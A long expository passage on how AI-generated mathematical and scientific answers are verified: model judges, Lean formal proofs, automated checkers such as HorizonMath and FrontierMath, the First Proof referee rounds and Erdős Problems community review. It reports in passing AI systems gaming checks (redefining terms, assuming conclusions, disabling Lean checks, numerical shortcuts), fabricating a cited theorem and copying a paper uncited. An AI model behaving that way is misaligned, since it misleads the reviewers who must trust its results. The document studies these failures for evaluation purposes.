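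One example is an attempt at an Olympiad problem. It first shows that a set of numbers can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later step treats this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. The mistake is easy to miss when reading the whole solution, but much easier to see when the later step is in its own block next to the result it cites.

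To test the method on research mathematics, Barkallah and colleagues used the referees' reports from First Proof's second round. They left out one AI system whose proofs had many errors, and kept only proofs that the referees agreed were either essentially flawless or in need of major revisions. This left 16 proofs, three of them correct, with 24 distinct errors in the other 13. With GPT-5.5, an ordinary judge found 54% of the errors in one run and the block method found 66%. For each method, about three quarters of the reported errors matched one the referees had identified. Further runs brought the block method up to 71% but barely helped the ordinary judge.

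This is a real improvement, but the sample was small and fairly clean. It excludes proofs that divided the referees, which are probably the hardest to judge. The error counts also don't directly show how many proofs the method would judge correctly. Flawed proofs had nearly two known errors on average, and finding one is enough to reject a proof, so the method may catch more than 66% of flawed proofs. The sample had only three correct proofs, which is too few to estimate how often the method would wrongly reject one.

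The same study included 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, checked these papers and found only about 60% of the known errors with either method, even after eight runs. These errors were hard to catch, since the papers' own authors had missed them too. On competition problems, the same model found around 90% of the errors.

A model-based check can do better in a favorable setting. Specialists accepted every proof that the QED system's verifier had passed, but the system could revise a proof until it passed. The same acceptance rate isn't guaranteed on a platform that takes answers from any model on any subject.

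### What a formal proof settles

Lean can check a formal proof without a judge. The slide deck *Lean*, by the language's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives the example of a proof that 3 is odd. A number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1, so the proof must supply *k*. Lean accepts the proof if *k* is 1 and rejects it if *k* is 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. The kernel, the small program within Lean that makes this decision, checks a proof of a million lines in the same way, regardless of who wrote it or how persuasive it looks.

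A check that never accepts a wrong proof has 100% precision, even when only one submission in a thousand is correct.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, though, so a person has to confirm that it is the intended one. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone translates it into Lean and forgets "greater than 2", 2 becomes a counterexample, and a model can disprove the statement in a line or two. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would have no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

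Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Part of one Erdős problem asks about the "density" of a set, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it in the long run. If that share never settles on one value, mathematicians can use its upper or lower limit instead. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system disproved the claim for the exact density and proved it for the upper limit, while the version with the lower limit remained open. Lean could confirm both results, but it could not determine which question Erdős had meant. When Adamczewski and Bloom used a model to translate 18 conjectures for their benchmark, Bloom checked each translation himself.

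*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models, adds that an accepted proof also leaves open whether the result is new and whether it matters. For example, Lean will accept a model's proof of a result that has been in a textbook for fifty years.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows how easily readers can misunderstand "checked in Lean". Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it and says nobody had yet done so systematically for the OpenAI papers. A passage from the post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's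 conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

A model may also pass by exploiting the checking process. It could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, add the conclusion as an assumption, or switch off part of the checking. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean. Comparator keeps its own copy of the conjecture, requires the submission to prove exactly that statement from standard assumptions, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again in an isolated environment. Users have to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the isolation.

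Lean's checks can also fail. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits used a bug to make a tiny fake proof of the same theorem appear as checked in Lean (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. It gives little reason to doubt the thousands of proofs that never used it, but important proofs are worth rerunning on a corrected version, especially if a model wrote them and had an incentive to get them accepted by any means.

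Checking proofs in Lean can also miss good work. A model may find a correct argument but be unable to write it formally, perhaps because the argument uses a standard theorem missing from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The model would then have to prove that theorem too. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

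Writing formal proofs is getting easier, however. In mid-2026, Barkallah and colleagues still described formalizing research as months or years of expert effort, even with AI help. By November, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) offered instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could use to verify their own papers. If that works across most of mathematics, platforms could ask for a formal proof with each answer, and reviewers would only need to read the statement and the definitions it depends on.

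### Problems chosen because a program can check them

The answer to some open problems is an object that a program can test, so no proof is needed. For example, a Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Finding one is extremely hard, but a program can check a candidate in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

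Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, built a benchmark called HorizonMath from such problems. It has 113, of which 10 already have known solutions and serve for comparison. The programs perform different checks depending on the problem:

| Type of problem | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Find an exact formula for a number | An integral from physics, equal to about 1.77425 | Whether the formula's value matches the number to as many as 20 digits |
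| Beat a record | A table of whole numbers with no repeated differences, using a largest number below 112 | Whether the table is valid and better than the published one |
| Find an object that may not exist | Three 10-by-10 Latin squares, each pair of which fits together in a specified way | Whether the squares have every required property |

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems (11.5%). Seven of those were among the 10 with known solutions. The other six were among the 103 unsolved problems, and experts confirmed all six.

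Checking an exact formula is less conclusive than testing an object, because two different numbers can agree to many digits. The number *e* raised to the power π√163 matches a whole number to about 30 significant digits but is not a whole number. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a match as a strong conjecture until someone proves it.

The match also has to come from a real formula. A model could write a program that computes the integral numerically, which would give the right digits without explaining the result. A language model therefore inspects each answer for forbidden methods. One version of GPT-5.6 Sol produced 50 answers that had the right digits but broke the rules, and its score would have been several times higher without the inspection. So even this check depends partly on a language model's judgment, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may sometimes miss a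 loophole or reject a legitimate answer.

The research organization Epoch AI runs a similar collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, with a separate checking program for each problem. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians proposed the problems and an editorial board judged whether they were interesting enough. Some programs check for strong numerical evidence instead of proof. For example, a program can test whether a model factors particular numbers faster than any known method could, but it can't verify a general method for factoring large numbers quickly. Epoch AI adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

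Checking programs can also be wrong. By the end of July 2026, the collection had grown to 50 problems, but Epoch AI had removed two because their programs might have failed to recognize correct solutions, according to its *FrontierMath* change log. It later dropped another problem because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the program to check. The programs are hard to test in advance because nobody has a solution to try, so Epoch AI tests them on variants of the problems that have known solutions.

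Such a program can usually confirm only one of the two possible answers. It can check three suitable Latin squares, but if no such squares exist, there is nothing to submit and the problem stays on the list forever. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution that its programs could accept, so a model that fails on one of its problems may not have missed anything. Lean has an advantage here because a model can use it to prove that a conjecture is false. In July 2026, two months before the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Epoch AI chose not to use Lean, partly to avoid testing formalization skill along with mathematical skill, and partly because Lean is still maturing and is probably more prone to obscure bugs that AI systems might exploit.

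A program can't decide whether a solution was worth finding. The first problem in the collection that AI solved was a conjecture about hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian, who had worked on it since 2019, planned to write up the solution for publication, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI later removed the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough.

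### What automatic checks leave out

Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object, so they can't go into a collection like HorizonMath. Epoch AI notes that its list leans toward combinatorics and number theory, where objects are easy to specify. Lean covers far more problems, but only those that someone can state using definitions that are already in Mathlib or short enough to add.

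Outside mathematics, programs can more often show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. Nie and colleagues' examples include running code on difficult test cases and checking whether a physics answer conserves energy or has consistent units. An answer that passes may still be wrong in a way the test doesn't cover. The team left such specialized checks out of UQ's validator because they wanted one method for all 500 questions.

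For medicine, economics and most of biology, the evidence that would settle an open question often doesn't exist yet. Finding out whether a treatment works may require a trial that nobody has run, and checking the text of an answer can't replace that trial. For history and literature, the evidence usually exists but is scattered through books, archives and people's memories. Software could confirm that a source exists and contains a quoted sentence, but someone who knows the period would still have to decide whether the answer's interpretation of the sentence is correct.

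## What can expert reviewers verify when the answer is unknown?

Experts don't need an answer key to learn a good deal about a proposed answer. The fullest public record of how they do it comes from First Proof, whose organizers published referees' reports on 39 AI solutions to research problems in June 2026. The summaries by Abouzaid and colleagues show the referees checking five things:

| Check | What it can establish | Example from the 39 solutions |
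|---|---|---|
| Does the answer address the question? | That an answer is beside the point, even if it is true | A proof of a weaker theorem than the one in the problem |
| Does the claim hold in simple or extreme cases? | That a general claim is false | An inequality that fails when every length grows by the same factor |
| Is each step true, and does something support it? | That the argument fails as written | A lemma to which the referees found a counterexample |
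| Is the whole argument complete? | That the conclusion is true | A proof about lattices in which three referees found no mathematical fault |
| Is the result new? | That the referee knows of no earlier version | A family of cases in probability that appeared to be new |

Some answers don't address the question asked. On a problem in metric geometry, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) spent $208 proving a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. A referee can see that the theorem is weaker than the one requested by comparing the two statements, without knowing how to prove either.

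It is harder to say what would count as an answer to an open-ended question. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov contributed a problem about coins that each land heads with probability *p* and have weights that add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of *p* for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. They could prove this only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that proving it for every *p* up to 1/3 might be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil, a system that academics built mainly around OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, proved it for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a second family of fractions. It also gave counterexamples for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees recommended only minor revisions, although neither this solution nor the human one settles the whole question.

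Simple cases can expose a false claim quickly. Another attempt at the geometry problem, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes, stated two inequalities on its first page. A referee noticed that multiplying every length by *c* multiplies the left sides by *c*⁴ and the right sides by *c*⁵. No inequality of that form can hold at every size, so the referee could tell that both were false without knowing the right answer. Passing such tests proves much less than failing one. George Pólya's conjecture about prime factors holds for every whole number from 2 to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one.

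Reviewers can also reject a step without showing that it is false. Two solutions to the coin problem relied on similar comparison lemmas. The referees built a counterexample to one lemma. They noticed that a slightly weaker version of the other would prove a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open. They couldn't say whether the weaker version was true, but the cited sources didn't contain the lemma, and a step that hard needs a proof. They rejected both solutions.

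Novelty is the hardest of the five to establish, because reviewers can recognize only the earlier work they have come across. Jiang and colleagues describe a project by Feng and others in which a model screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems, and human experts then evaluated the results. They classified 13 as addressed. Eight of those already had a solution in the literature, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new. Reviewers can say only that a solution seems new, because they may have missed an earlier paper, and volunteers who search the literature do sometimes find one.

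### Why rejecting is usually quicker than approving

A referee has to check a whole proof before approving it but can reject it on finding one fatal error. For the geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Proposition 9.1 contains no such statement. The rest of the solution followed trivially from the invented theorem, so looking up one reference was enough to reject it. All three referees noticed that the theorem was invented.

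The UCLA system's proof about lattices was judged essentially flawless, but only after three people had worked through the whole argument. One of them found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because the technical arguments ran together with no explanation of their purpose. This is a common problem with correct AI proofs. Mathematicians usually tell readers where the difficulty in a paper lies, which also shows referees where to check most carefully.

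Rejecting an answer is not always quick, though. In a problem about a heat equation with random noise, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real theorem but claimed that it holds everywhere, when it holds only *almost* everywhere (outside a set of measure zero). The whole difficulty of the problem lies in that exception, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes similar recurring errors in models' answers to First Proof's first set of problems, such as citing a result as if it were stronger than it is or making the crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

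Referees can spend longer on an unsupported step than on a false one. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, relied on a claim for which it cited two sources. One proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but came up with only some ideas. They debated whether the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection, and the editors rejected it.

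One error can also invalidate several results. Jiang and colleagues recount that on October 7, 2026, OpenAI withdrew three of the mathematics manuscripts it had just released, because all three depended on a construction that a sign error had invalidated. Finding that error was enough to reject all three manuscripts, whereas approving them would have required someone to read them all.

### How large a gap can a proof have?

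Published proofs leave things out too, so referees need a rule for which omissions matter. In First Proof's second round, a solution with errors or gaps passed with minor revisions if referees were so confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the problems that nobody would need to review the fixes. Otherwise, it needed major revisions at best.

Other evaluators use different standards for judging gaps in a solution. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two policies. Under its policy for olympiad problems, a gap is substantial if a nontrivial argument is missing, even if the final answer is right and the intended strategy is apparent. Under its policy for research problems, a gap is minor if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, unless someone has verified a reason why the route fails. This applies even if the missing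 argument is nontrivial and hard to supply.

Reviewers applying these policies can reach opposite verdicts on the same proof. If a proof omits a lemma that would take an expert a week to prove, the gap is substantial by the olympiad standard but may be minor by the research standard. The proof would also fail First Proof's test, since nobody would accept such a lemma without reading its proof.

Under the lenient policy, a reviewer accepts a proof unless they find a reason to reject it. This may be reasonable when the theorem is known to be true, because a missing step can probably be filled in. It is risky for an open conjecture, because the missing step may be the entire reason the conjecture is open. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI solutions often worked out the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes with a remark that they follow from "standard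 arguments". Reviewers who accept stated but unproved claims would therefore overlook what these systems most often get wrong.

### First Proof's three rounds

The first round, in February 2026, was an experiment with no formal grading. Abouzaid and colleagues gave the public about a week to try the ten questions with any AI system and share the results, ideally with a complete transcript. Participants discussed the solutions on a public message board.

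Nobody knows exactly how well the models did. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models together solved "maybe eight of the problems" but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. The Sociable reported that the organizers' own tests had produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. OpenAI thought that six of its own solutions were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them. Some solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, and it could be hard to tell how much of the work was the AI's and how much came from mathematicians guiding it.

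For the second round, in June, the organizers ran the systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help after the start. They accepted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, ProofCouncil, the UCLA system, and Momus, a Princeton system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave the solutions random animal names to conceal which system had written them. The people who had contributed the problems suggested referees, and 30 took part, three for each problem. Two or three of them reviewed each solution, and an editorial board then turned their reports into a single verdict. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

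The verdicts in the published summaries add up as follows:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| UCLA system | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions (44%) passed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, but no system passed on more than six. ProofCouncil submitted nothing on the lattice problem because of errors in OpenAI's service. The organizers thought it would plausibly have earned the top rating there, since its main base model did. This probably explains why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven".

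The referees flagged missing or incorrect references in 23 of the 39 solutions, including many that passed. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about folded Möbius bands followed a paper by Richard Schwartz line by line in places, including the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that such a solution from a human would have been flagged as plagiarism. It passed because, under the rules, a correct and comprehensible solution should get at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. "Passed" in this round therefore means mathematically sound or close to it, and many of the 17 solutions that passed were not ready for a journal.

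The published summaries suggest that referees rarely disagreed by much. For one solution in computability theory, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and another chose "minor revisions" because some of the wording was hard to understand. For a solution in operator algebras, one referee's rating fell between major revisions and rejection. The summaries describe no case in which one referee would have passed a solution that another would have failed. The referees may have agreed more than people working alone would have, because they worked in the same building for two days and could ask each other mathematical questions.

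In that round, a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof, though two or three experts still had to read it. The third round, in October, changed the incentive. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, describe a scale for correctness from −1 to 1. A blank or an admittedly partial solution scored 0. If a sound solution earns 1 and a worthless one loses 1, a system whose solution has probability *p* of being sound can expect

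*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

points from submitting it. It should therefore submit only when *p* is above one half. A system that can't estimate its own chances will lose points, as it probably should, since poor self-knowledge wastes the referees' time.

Siege, Anthropic's system built on Claude Opus 5.5, left five problems blank and passed three of the five it answered. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and passed seven. ProofCouncil passed nine, MerLean (another academic system) passed four, and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, passed none. The referees had five fewer solutions to check from Siege, but nobody knows how many of the blank problems it would have answered correctly.

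A pass required an average correctness score of at least 0.5, which allowed for small errors that are easy to fix. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that the referees scored exposition and attribution separately this time, so a pass no longer hid plagiarism or muddled writing. In its announcement of the results, First Proof reported that only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition, which matters because a proof that is hard to read is also hard to check.

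Scores from a model-based validator aren't comparable with these results. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report that their system, Ansatz, produced complete solutions to nine of the second round's ten problems, including the geometry problem that no official entrant solved. However, a model within Ansatz judged those solutions, and the developers warn that such outcomes differ from expert validation.

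### The referees had a head start

First Proof's problems already had human solutions, so its referees were in a different position from someone reviewing an answer to an open question. Abouzaid and colleagues don't say whether the second-round referees received those solutions, but the reports often compare the AI's argument with the human one. One referee wrote that a geometry solution had some of the author's ideas "but not the most novel idea". On the Möbius problem, a referee complained that the UCLA system had cited other papers but not "mine", which suggests that the referee was Schwartz, who had contributed the problem and written the human solution.

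Knowing the answer saved reviewers work. Momus tried to prove that a certain structure in computability theory doesn't exist, but the contributors had already constructed one. On the matroid problem it again tried to prove a false statement, which was part of why the referees agreed to reject the solution right away. If both questions had been open, a reviewer would have had to find the false step in each proof, and might have missed it.

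A referee who knows the intended proof also knows where the difficulty is. In the coin problem, the human authors' main insight was a link to an old conjecture about sums of numbers. The referees could check each solution for that link and note that no system had found it. Without the human solution, the referees might never have thought of the link themselves.

The organizers could measure how much knowing the human solution helps referees by giving it to some and withholding it from others, then comparing how often each group accepts a flawed proof and how long the reading takes. This would give a much better idea of how far to trust expert review on UQ, where nobody has a solution.

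Privately held answers also affect how the scores can be interpreted. Apart from the coin problem, which its contributors had only partly solved, First Proof chose problems with complete human solutions of at most 12 pages, even in the third round. Most failures are therefore informative, because the system has usually missed a short solution that exists. Failure on an open conjecture is harder to interpret, because the conjecture may be false or its shortest proof may run to 300 pages. The questions were also well posed, because someone had already found the right way to ask them. Abouzaid and colleagues say that many of the first-round questions were lemmas from larger works and not important enough to publish alone.

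Success on such problems is weaker evidence about open ones. In the second round, systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published results. Human effort was a poor guide to what they would find difficult:

| Problem | Time the human authors reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lattices | Four to five months of serious effort | Two systems essentially flawless, one for $11 |
| Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | Every system rejected, one after spending $951 |
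| Combinatorial topology | Three or four hours | All four systems passed |

A problem may take people a long time because they lack an idea that a model happens to have, or a short time because they have years of experience that the model lacks. A mathematician's estimate that an open problem "should take a good student a month" is therefore weak evidence of when an AI will solve it.

GPT-6 Astra passed seven of ten First Proof problems but solved two of the 68 open conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom gave it. Part of that difference comes from the tests' other rules, such as the requirement to write proofs in Lean, although the budget for a single conjecture was several times the $36 that Astra's entire First Proof run cost. Still, a 70% score on First Proof is not a reliable forecast of results on open conjectures.

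### Checking results that nobody had before

Experts have also reviewed AI results that nobody knew in advance. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. Disproving this requires arrangements with far more such pairs for arbitrarily large *n*, so reviewers have to follow an argument that covers all of them rather than count pairs in a single drawing. Mathematicians did so and wrote a companion paper to OpenAI's result.

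The reviewers had no human solution to compare against and did not know in advance which way the answer went. The problem was famous, which makes experts willing to read a proposed solution, but a specialist would gain less from spending a week checking most of the answers awaiting review on UQ.

*ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its system solved an open problem that one of the paper's own authors had submitted. The team asked three outside experts to read the solution, and they judged the results new and the argument "likely correct". The submitting author and these experts have since verified most of the proof while preparing a follow-up publication. Experts can judge a proof "likely correct" after a careful reading, but writing a paper that depends on the result requires them to check the rest and gives them a reason to do so.

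Formal proofs reduce what experts have to check but don't eliminate it. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, together with proof code in Lean. The manuscript constructs a fluid flow that starts from rest and reaches infinite speed in finite time under a smooth force. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the official problem and decide who deserves credit for the ideas. Jiang and colleagues note that three days after the release, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, called the problem "apparently" settled and said it would take its time over evaluation and credit.

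### Where experts can only make an informed guess

In most other fields, as in mathematics, experts can reject an answer that misreads the question, cites a paper that doesn't exist, or contradicts a known fact. But they can't confirm an answer the way they can in mathematics. Nothing in a proposal for an experiment guarantees that the experiment will work, so experts who rate the proposal highly are predicting that it will.

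*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models make such judgments about AI safety research. Each model chose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs, and the researchers compared its choices with experts' labels. The best model matched 60% of the labels, and the researchers estimated that humans would match 77%. Random guessing would match half on average, but with only 92 pairs it would reach 60% about one time in 25, so even the best model's lead over guessing is uncertain.

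People match the expert labels on 77% of pairs. Careful reading can settle a disagreement about a proof, but it may not settle disagreements about these labels, because two people may understand a proposal perfectly and still expect different results. The labels record expert opinion, so a model that matched all of them would have learned to agree with experts, which is useful only to the extent that the experts are right.

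To find out whether they are right, someone has to carry out the proposals. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested ideas this way in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, after an earlier study in which experts in language processing rated an AI's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea, from either a human or an AI. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

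After the projects were carried out, scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure the reviewers used: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. On several measures, the human ideas moved ahead. The sample was small, with 43 projects in one field, but the ideas were assigned at random, so it is unlikely that the human ideas did better because stronger researchers picked them. The first reviewers had judged only the written ideas, and the AI's were apparently more appealing on paper than as finished projects. The projects took more than 100 hours each, or over 4,300 hours of skilled work in total. Nobody will spend that much time on every answer that a model submits to an open platform.

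Even answers that experts have approved in advance can be wrong. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used human experts and an AI that searches the literature, and estimated that published evidence directly contradicts about 29% of the official answers. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a few oganesson atoms, each lasting a fraction of a second, and theory predicts that the element would be a solid and quite reactive.

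The exam's rules made some errors likely. Question writers got credit for questions that the models failed, which could include questions where the models were right and the official answer was wrong. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. When the exam's makers later had experts recheck the biology, chemistry and health questions, they estimated that about 18% had disputed answers. The two audits covered slightly different sets of questions, and some answers depend on assumptions that not all experts accept.

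## What does an open community catch that appointed reviewers miss?

First Proof's organizers tested their first ten problems on language models before releasing them, to make sure that no answers were already available. But within days, an answer to one of the problems turned up online. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the problem came from Fields Medalist Martin Hairer, who had overlooked a partial proof in an archived copy of his website.

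A panel has a harder job when someone else asked the question fifty years ago. Its members have to judge the new answer, and also find out whether the question was already answered and what the person who asked it meant. The Erdős Problems website, which began as one mathematician's private list, is a public record of professionals, students and amateurs doing this work together.

### From a private list to a test of AI

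Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. As Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts, he gathered a couple of hundred in early 2023 and put them on a website so he could reach the list from anywhere. ChatGPT wrote the site's code. Erdős had worded some problems ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. He hoped modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones.

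In August 2025, at the suggestion of colleagues, Bloom added a comment thread to each problem. Most threads got only a comment or two, but some turned into discussions. In early November, Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted an argument about Problem 1102. Later that day Terence Tao, one of the best-known mathematicians alive, replied that it had a flaw. The two traded comments until Tao agreed that the argument worked. Van Doorn says the collaboration wouldn't have been possible without the comments section.

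AI companies took an interest because the site collected the problems in one place and marked whether each one was open. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. By August 2026 the number of solved problems had grown by about 145, but 652 were still open because Bloom had kept adding new ones.

Someone posts a claimed solution on the problem's page, and whoever is interested reviews it, without an appointed referee. They check the argument and whether it answers the question, look for earlier solutions, and ask how much of the work an AI did. A formal proof may settle whether the argument is valid. When the participants agree, Bloom updates the problem's status, but a later comment can still overturn the verdict.

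### Ten solutions that were already in print

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University came across Problem 339 on the site. It concerns a set of numbers from which you can make every large enough whole number by adding at most *r* of its members. Erdős and Ronald Graham had asked whether the sums of exactly *r* different members must make up some fixed share of all whole numbers. Sawhney thought the problem looked too easy to be open, so he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution.

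He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used GPT-5 to search for published solutions to every problem the site listed as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found complete solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten others.

Some of these solutions would have been very hard to find with an ordinary search. The paper that settles Problem 515 proves a more general theorem in different terms and doesn't mention Erdős or his question. The solution to Problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. The published review of the 1961 paper doesn't mention the solution.

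In the ten results OpenAI announced that October, the model had located existing solutions. "AI finds solutions to ten open problems" could be misread as saying that the model worked them out itself. Locating solutions is still useful. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on another Erdős problem, number 490, before finding that someone had already solved it in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

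This episode is only modest evidence for open review, because two specialists using a strong model did most of the work. Several people had already discussed Problem 339 on its thread without finding the solution. The site provided a list of claims to check and a place to correct them, so that later researchers wouldn't repeat the search.

### A correction on Christmas Day

In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which is about sums of sets of integers. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem by itself before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto, who had made the same mistake once before, accepted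 the correction and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature.

A referee who had only checked the steps of Barreto's proof would have had no reason to look for the 1977 paper. The thread was open to anyone who happened to know of that paper, and someone did. This was only partly luck. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AI system Aletheia had identified the published solution during a run from December 2 to 9, and that their team helped correct the claim. They had been withholding their results until they could check them all. If they had posted this one on the thread immediately, Barreto could have seen it before announcing anything.

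Experts can make the same mistake in their own field. Bubeck and colleagues include an account by Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had wondered for years about a question on error-correcting codes. GPT-5 proved half of the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the full answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro the question from scratch, it cited Alon's paper.

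### Problem 728 and the question Erdős meant

Barreto and Price's next attempt succeeded, but first the community had to decide what the problem was. Problem 728 asks how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* if

*a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!

where *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*. Without further conditions this is trivial. If *a* equals *n*, both expressions become *n*! *b*!, so one divides the other, and the excess is *b*, which can be as large as you like. The problem becomes interesting only with a condition that rules out such cases, for example by keeping *a* and *b* a fixed proportion below *n*.

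According to Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Barreto posted a proof on January 4, 2026, but the wording on the site was vague, and his proof settled only one version of the question. The commenters agreed on what Erdős had probably meant and classified the proof as a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version. It said yes, and on January 6 Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, produced a formal proof in Lean. The proof shows that the excess can be roughly any chosen multiple of the logarithm of *n*, for infinitely many *n*.

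Some commenters then questioned whether the AI had solved the problem alone, because they thought the second attempt relied on a person's mathematical observation. Barreto said he hadn't given the model any such observation, and Tao vouched for this. A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that people thought AI had solved, searched the literature and found no earlier solution this time.

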